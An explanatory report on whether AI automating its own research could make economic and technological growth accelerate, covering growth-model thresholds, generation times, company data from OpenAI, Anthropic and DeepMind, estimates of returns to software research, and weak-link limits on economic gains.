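Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the surprisingly low threshold of 13% of tasks. In Davidson and colleagues' account for general readers, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive. At 8%, the sum is about 0.6, so one doubling of the machine workforce causes 0.6 of a further doubling, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. At a sum of 0.9, the total would be 10 doublings.

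The threshold depends heavily on the figure for chips. If chip research gets harder twice as fast as the record from 1971 to 2014 implies (βH = 0.4), machines would have to do 20% of all tasks instead of 13%. The figure for general research hardly affects the threshold when machines spread evenly across sectors, but it matters a lot when they work only in general research. If βA is 1, as the evidence for growth in equal steps suggests, the sum for that row of the table rises from 0.54 to 1.67, and automating all general research would be more than enough to reach the threshold.

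The model also assumes that more work on the automated tasks can always make up for less on the others. If machines do 13% of the tasks, a thousandfold rise in their number raises output about 2.5-fold, and another thousandfold rise does the same. If extra work on some tasks can't fully make up for too little on others, the tasks that only people can do would eventually stop these gains. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

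In a simple simulation in the paper, output reaches infinity within six years. The simulation follows recent trends in AI progress and assumes that machines do all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. AI progress is already fast. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

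The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks, and the paper presents it as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also depends on the 5% automation assumed outside software. Without that automation, the sum is exactly 1 and the reaction doesn't feed itself. With it, the sum rises by 0.33, of which chip research supplies 0.25. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be just below 1 and there would be no explosion. The simulation shows that reasonable-looking numbers can produce a very fast takeoff, but slightly different numbers that look just as reasonable produce none.

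### Whether machines must design their successors

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says AI hasn't reached this point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR avoids it as a technical term and instead asks how strong the feedback is.

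The explosion condition supports this choice, because full autonomy and acceleration are different thresholds. When a machine designs its successor without any help, fS is 1. If βS is 0.8, the software loop then contributes 1.25 and progress accelerates. If βS is 1.2, it contributes only 0.83, and progress slows unless other loops make up the difference. Machine-designed successors would therefore be sufficient on their own only if the difficulty of improving software rises slowly enough, and the best estimates are close to the dividing line.

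Even at the dividing line, where the machines' own contribution only keeps software progress steady, progress would accelerate if companies kept buying more chips. With λ and βS both equal to 1, A cancels out of the growth equation and leaves g = δC. Software then improves at a steady percentage rate if the amount of computing is fixed, and twice as fast if the amount doubles.

Machine-designed successors aren't strictly necessary either. If people continued to do all research on AI software and chips, the condition would be fY + 0.54 fA > 1. If machines did all general research, they would also have to do more than 46% of the work in production, which is possible in principle.

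But this route requires much more automation. Machines that do a fifth of chip research can bring the economy to the threshold. Without any automation of software or chip research, machines would have to do all other research and nearly half of all production to reach it. So if growth does explode, the most likely cause is machines that help design better machines, although people could still do most of the designing. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

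### Machines that copy themselves

Trammell and Korinek (2023) compare automation in production with automation in research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. If machines could do all the work in production, they could build copies of themselves, and labour would no longer limit output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this would greatly raise growth even if the machines didn't improve themselves.

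Once machines could copy themselves, human research that brings only steady growth today would make growth accelerate. Suppose each machine can build one copy of itself per year and the economy uses all its machines this way. The number of machines then doubles every year, even if nobody invents anything. If human engineers also keep improving the design, so that each machine can build two copies in the second year and three in the third, the number of machines doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third.

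Land and other natural resources could keep growth from continually accelerating, but they wouldn't prevent a large increase in the growth rate. Their share of output is now below 5%. In a model with a fixed population and technology that improves 1% a year, output grows about 1.5% a year when capital receives a third of income. If automation raises capital's share to 95% and resources receive the other 5%, steady growth rises to 20% a year. Resources would limit output more tightly if machines couldn't find substitutes for them, but probably only after a long boom.

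A growth explosion also wouldn't require AI to improve rapidly. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Suppose a robot costs ten times as much as the worker it would replace, and its price never falls. If wages grow by 1.5% a year, the robot becomes competitive after about 155 years. A growth explosion could therefore start without machines that design their successors, but people might have to wait a long time for it.

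Automating research alone is less certain to raise growth. If people still do the work in production, the number of machine researchers rises only in proportion to output, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about a third for the whole economy, so growth would still fade if the population were fixed. If the population grew 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in technology from about 0.33% a year to 0.5%.

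A temporary boost could still be enormous. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. With β at 3.1, a hundredfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology about 4.4 times as good as it would otherwise have been, an improvement that takes about 150 years at 1% a year. The virtual researchers could also work out how to automate production, which would make the faster growth permanent.

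Machines might face weaker diminishing returns than people. A laboratory can build a larger AI system, whereas it can't join two researchers' brains. The average ability of researchers may also fall as more people go into research, but a company can copy its best machine researcher. Correcting for falling ability raises one estimate of λ/β from a third to three-fifths, which is still below 1. The ratio is about 5 for chips and probably above 1 for software.

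Other factors could limit this acceleration. Some experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers may raise the growth rate only up to a ceiling. Researchers may also need information that comes only from use, such as how a drug affects patients or how a machine performs in a factory, and that information grows with the economy rather than with the number of chips. Firms may also invest less in research if each invention soon loses its market to the next.

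Automating production and automating research strengthen each other. Trammell and Korinek find that once production is fully automated, growth becomes hyperbolic if machines have any positive effect on research, however steeply ideas get harder to find, as long as resources don't limit growth. Acceleration is therefore safest to predict when machines do both, because it doesn't require a favourable value of β.

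### Acceleration without infinity

The machines that double in the first year and triple in the second grow faster than exponentially, but their number never becomes infinite. Ord argues that this kind of growth deserves more attention. Economists usually write the improvement per year as A raised to a power, which means that any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

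In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so it doubles when A rises from 1,000 to 1 million and doubles again when A reaches 1 trillion. Growth keeps accelerating, but A is finite at every date. This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

If the model treats improvement as continuous, this middle range is narrow. It becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. An AI company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. A finite number of rounds can produce only a finite improvement, however large the gain from each round. So growth can't reach infinity by a given date unless infinitely many rounds happen before it.

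Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how this might happen in 1985. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If the times keep halving, all the doublings together take four years. The table compares this case with one where the generation time stays at two years and one where it can't fall below three months. Capability doubles with each generation in all three cases.

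| Generations completed | Capability | Always two years | Halves each time | Halves, but never below three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 20 | Just under 4 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 40 | Just under 4 | 7.75 |

In the last column, growth accelerates for almost four years and then settles at a steady 16-fold a year, which is exponential growth again but much faster than before. A minimum of three months per loop is plausible, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Companies might shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far a model can be improved this way.

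Even if generation times shrink towards zero, infinitely many generations may not fit into a finite time. If generations take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, 31 of them take just over four years and 12,367 take ten years, and the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, as in Solomonoff's example, even adding the same small improvement in each generation leads to infinite improvement within that time. Ord proves that reaching infinity in a finite time requires both generation times with a finite total and improvements that add up without limit.

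He expects the generation time to stop falling well before it reaches zero. Generation times also vary widely across AI development. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, developing a better training method takes months, and rewriting a program that controls how an AI system uses its tools may take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same.

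Ord therefore thinks an explosion could have several phases. AI would improve exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially as machines take over and shorten the loop. Once the loop can't get much shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the systems approach some limit. That limit could come from the chips, the training data or the basic design of the AI, long before the systems reach any limit on intelligence itself.

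This weakens predictions of infinite growth but barely weakens the claim that machines could accelerate innovation. Innovation accelerates, in the ordinary sense, if its growth rate rises for a few years and then stays high. Even if the growth curve kept its shape, research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

Such a process would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. A few years of data can't show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on how returns and generation times change in the future. Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the unit of measurement, as in the dispute over transistors and research productivity. Ord gives the example of chess computers, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength.

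### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The equations so far assume that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumption makes little sense for AI research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

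Tadepalli's model replaces the single measure A with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that machines can do. Efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of computing. The model keeps the number of human researchers and chips fixed to test whether better software alone could make progress accelerate.

More efficient machines can't keep accelerating innovation unless they can also do more of the research tasks, because people still have to do the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and machines can do half of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, the company's research output can't exceed that of about 5,900 people, even with a billion machine researchers. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 366,000 people.

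Making machines more capable without making them more efficient isn't enough, because computing power is limited. If the company's chips can do only as much work as 5,000 people, its total can't exceed 6,000, however many kinds of task the machines can do. A new capability only spreads the same computing over more tasks. The machine population stays constant without efficiency gains, which act like population growth by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers.

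So both kinds of progress have to be fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and extra speed in one can't make up for too little in the other. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, as with r, so the threshold for each is again 1.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
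| Both | | | 49% |

With efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling of total research so far makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient, while steady growth requires exactly 2. These returns are equivalent to a βS of about 0.93, close to the value of 1 in the four-sector calculation. Each doubling of research also raises the ceiling set by human researchers about 11-fold, so capability seems to have plenty of room to grow.

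The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each using different values from the plausible range for every input. Progress accelerates in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, and in 7% the reverse happens. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges come from rough and partly outdated data. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more reliable, since efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

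The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Tadepalli uses the growth of this horizon to infer how fast machines are taking over research tasks. But Ord points out that the horizon could rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. The capabilities that matter for research may therefore be growing more slowly than the horizon suggests.

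The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest possible bottlenecks. Including it would make an explosion less likely. But in the model, machines also never take over every research task, and a machine that chooses research projects better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task. If machines did everything, or had much better judgement than people about what to try next, progress might accelerate even where the model predicts a slowdown.

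Better data on how quickly AI becomes more efficient would help most in predicting whether progress accelerates. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, whereas knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

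## Measurements of AI's effect on research, including its own

A biologist who uses AI to predict a protein's shape gets her result sooner, but her result doesn't improve the AI. When an engineer uses AI to find a cheaper way to train AI, next year's engineers start with a better tool. Outside researchers have studied AI's help to science in some very large samples, but the evidence on its help to AI research comes almost entirely from three companies, which choose what to publish.

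### More papers on fewer topics

Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to Castellacci and colleagues, Hao's team found that scientists who used AI in their work published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the spread of AI shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%, because AI-assisted work moved towards the areas with the most data.

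The threefold difference probably overstates how much AI would help an average scientist, since ambitious people with large teams may be the first to adopt it. The gain in citations also can't extend to everyone, because scientists mostly compete for each other's attention, and a larger share for one group leaves less for the rest.

A study of 2.1 million preprints found smaller gains, with output up by 24% to 89% depending on the field and the author. Gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, which suggests that much of the help was with writing. Complex prose used to be a sign of a better manuscript, but among AI-assisted manuscripts it is now a sign of a weaker one. An audit of medical papers found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023.

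So far, little of this has reached the wider economy. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, made before the current systems existed, that AI will add only 0.66% to total factor productivity over a decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

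### Machine-made proofs

By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026. OpenAI's AI proved that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Another result is a proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage.

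The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October with a proof that Lean has checked, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed for decades, holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that its model had found the core algorithm without human input.

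In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that his colleagues had been giving open problems to their models for more than a year. These groundbreaking answers began suddenly when they switched to a somewhat better model. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

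Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a program can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty. An AI system can make a thousand attempts, keep the one that works, and train on its successes. But a new drug has to work in a patient and a new battery in a car, and Chan and colleagues point out that feedback from the real world can be slow, noisy and expensive.

Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of design and analysis and eight years of trials. If AI made the design and analysis a hundred times faster, development would still take just over eight years. That is about 25% faster overall, and a second hundredfold improvement would make almost no further difference. AI could also design drugs that fail less often, which might matter more, but companies would still need trials to find out whether they do.

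Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "narrow" abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than "broad" ones. Narrow abilities are those that help with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, because a training run produces a clear score but can take weeks and many chips.

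### What AI agents do inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each of their own workdays. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high, but so was the supply of chips.

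Running time doesn't measure how much the agents achieve, so OpenAI had an AI system review its researchers' sessions, judge whether each task succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

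Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

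Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. This could bias the success rate up or down. Researchers who learn what agents do well will hand over more of that work, which raises the rate, but researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder work, which lowers it.

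A success rate of 46% also doesn't show how much faster research goes, because that depends on how long the remaining work takes. If agents did half of all the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other half, research would go only twice as fast. People still make most of the important decisions. According to Infobae, researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of those working on pretraining said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

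Anthropic's figures have risen even faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. The companies define and count tasks differently, so their percentages aren't comparable.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these internal data undermine popular forecasts. Forecasters who extend trends from benchmarks, which consist of tasks that a computer can mark, expect AI to complete projects lasting years by 2027. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those trends would imply. This matters for Tadepalli's simulations, which use benchmark task lengths to infer how fast machines are taking over research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which built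 the best-known of these benchmarks, also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Google DeepMind's account is the most cautious. The company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress as of October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

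The two statements are compatible, because AI could be supplying the extra research effort that the company needs just to keep its pace.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its zero point is arbitrary, so percentage growth is meaningless and analysts use points per year instead. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find that models trained with ten times as much computing score about 15 points higher, so a steady rise in the index already represents exponential growth in the models' inputs.

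Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress in AI capabilities sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three of its four measures show the change. The fourth, which uses unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, fits a single straight line. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on tasks of that kind, so the speed-up may be partly limited to the abilities that companies trained for.

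The recent change within OpenAI looks modest. The Russian technology site iXBT reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

Anthropic's data show a much larger change. The company gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training hadn't caused the speedup.

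Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the company would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff who answered informal polls thought the newest model made them 12 times as productive, though METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. That figure is far above the company's overall speedup of 1.9 times, so little of the speedup people perceive in their own work may carry through to the company's progress.

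The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with one model, Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

METR names two reasons why 1.9 may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could help others go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News'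 *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free access to their models.

The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki published each model's log-perplexity, or loss, on a sample of the company's own code. A loss of 0.99, GPT-3.5's score, means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely next tokens (pieces of text), and a loss of 0.76 reduces that number to 2.1. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

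This is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and underused computing.

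The earlier data support this reading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. The factor of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period when pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but he doubts that it is.

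### Returns to software research

AI could accelerate its own development without more chips only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. On a steady growth path, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, r is 1 if both triple every year, and about 1.6 if efficiency triples while effort doubles.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the methods for estimating such returns, from this simple division to statistical models fitted to whole data series. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work, along with a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for the finding that a research force of fixed size would make slower and slower progress in software. Software research therefore has diminishing returns too, and the disagreement is about the size of r.

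Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But small changes in the data change r a lot, as the table shows. Its rows cover the range of published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves.

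| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Neither growth rate is easy to measure. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, but not all of them were researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing goes into running AI systems that do research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is already large, research effort has been growing much faster than staff numbers, and the true r is lower.

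Analysts estimate efficiency, like TFP, as a remainder. They take the improvement in a model's abilities, subtract what they would expect from the extra computing, and credit the rest to better algorithms, so an error in the computing estimate causes an error in the efficiency estimate. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that public estimates of the computing used to train its models have typically been too high. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of improvement in recent years. If outsiders have overestimated the growth of training computing at other companies too, they have underestimated the growth of efficiency, and the lower rows of the table become more plausible.

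Hans Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that many algorithmic advances help large models much more than small ones. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which new algorithms help only models above a certain size. A company that stopped adding chips would then eventually stop benefiting from new algorithms, however many its machine researchers invented. The historical record can't rule this out, because the companies were adding chips the whole time.

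Better data may also account for some of the progress that analysts credit to algorithms. Companies can probably benefit only once from filtering bad text out of the training data, but machines might keep producing better practice problems for much longer.

### Whether experiments need more computing

AI companies use most of their computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, with the rest going to experiments. If an idea has no value until it is tested, a million machine researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

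How much this limits progress depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Suppose a 1% increase in researchers raises research effort by a third of 1%, and a 1% increase in computing for experiments raises it by two-thirds of 1%. A thousandfold increase in machine researchers alone would then raise research effort tenfold. That would be a one-off boost, and progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 3. If researchers can replace computing more easily than this, computing limits progress less. If they can replace it less easily, there is a limit to how far adding researchers can raise effort.

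Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute computing for researchers in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that period. The more easily a company can substitute one for the other, the more its computing per researcher should have grown in response, with almost no change if it needs both in fixed proportions.

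The estimate of how well labour can substitute for computing in AI research depends on what counts as an experiment. The data suggest that the two substitute well if researchers need a given amount of computing, but hardly at all if they need a given number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which need more computing every year. Data from four companies over ten years can't show which assumption is right.

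Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for experiments designed to address this debate. A company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

In the survey behind OpenAI's November update, the median answer was that a team would give up 30% of its computing, or 40% of its staff, to keep its coding agents for three months. If those losses are equally harmful, computing matters about 1.4 times as much as people. If research effort depends only on computing and staff, and doubles when both double, the answers also imply that agents raise a team's effort by only about 23%. This is a rough estimate based on the opinions of about 100 employees, but it is far below the speed-ups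 that engineers report for themselves.

Events at OpenAI in August also suggest that chips are scarce. The company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, evidently because researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. METR, however, saw no sign at Anthropic that computing, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

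### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turn these estimates into a single test. They ask how much a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The condition is

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from comparing models of different sizes. A 1% increase in computing is associated with a rise of about 0.065 index points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in software efficiency has the same effect. They set r to 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. The gain per point must then be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

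If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive, and r is 1, the software eventually becomes 15% more efficient. That gain is worth about one more index point, so the process repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at the time found no clear benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

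At 9%, each point leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. The loop more than doubles the effect of any outside improvement, but the successive gains shrink toward zero.

The 9% estimate relies on engineers' opinions of their own speed, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. The engineers were also describing Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the 16 points. Labour is only part of research effort. The table shows how the comparison changes with different inputs.

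| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Engineers became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Efficiency grows 6-fold a year, not 3-fold | 9% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |

The published result that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore less secure than the gap between the 9% gain and the 15% threshold suggests. The errors in the engineers' reports make the true gain smaller, probably by a lot, but faster growth in efficiency would lower the threshold. With both corrections at their most extreme, the gain would be 3% and the threshold 7%, so the loop would still fall short.

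The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which the gain per point probably rose. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the recent gain would be about 13% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

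Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, such as rewriting the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could at most double the chip's speed, and progress would then depend on the parts of AI research where machines help less. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind.

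An AI company could directly measure how much a newer model helps its research by randomly assigning some research teams the newer model and the rest an older one, then comparing how much each group achieved.

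## Simulations and forecasts of growth when machines do research

Faster AI research makes people richer only if better AI then raises the output of the other things they need. Economists who model this step get results ranging from almost no change to unlimited incomes. Most of the spread comes from their assumptions about how well work that machines can do substitutes for work they can't, and how quickly machines take over the remaining work.

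### Why unlimited software would add only 2%

Even if AI could design drugs instantly, patients would still wait years for new ones, because the trials would be no faster.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. If machines could do all of its tasks with unlimited productivity and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 2%, because building a house or nursing a patient would take as much work as before. Economists call such tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. The general formula is

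new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes to the tasks machines take over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This elasticity measures how far people shift towards a kind of work when it gets cheaper. If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in its relative price leads them to use only about 5% more of it, so they end up spending less on it in total. The exponent is then 1, and 1 / 0.98 gives the 2%.

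| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from unlimited software (2% of the economy) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The history of computers gives good reason to think the elasticity is below 1. Chips now hold tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Most estimates of how easily machines replace labour across the economy lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Because these estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits and use 0.3.

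In the table, however, the replaced workers stay idle. If everyone who had worked on software did something else equally useful, the 2% gain would be about 4%. For cognitive work with σ at 0.3, the gain would rise from 19% to about 78% if the replaced workers were equally useful in all the remaining work, though many would need time to retrain.

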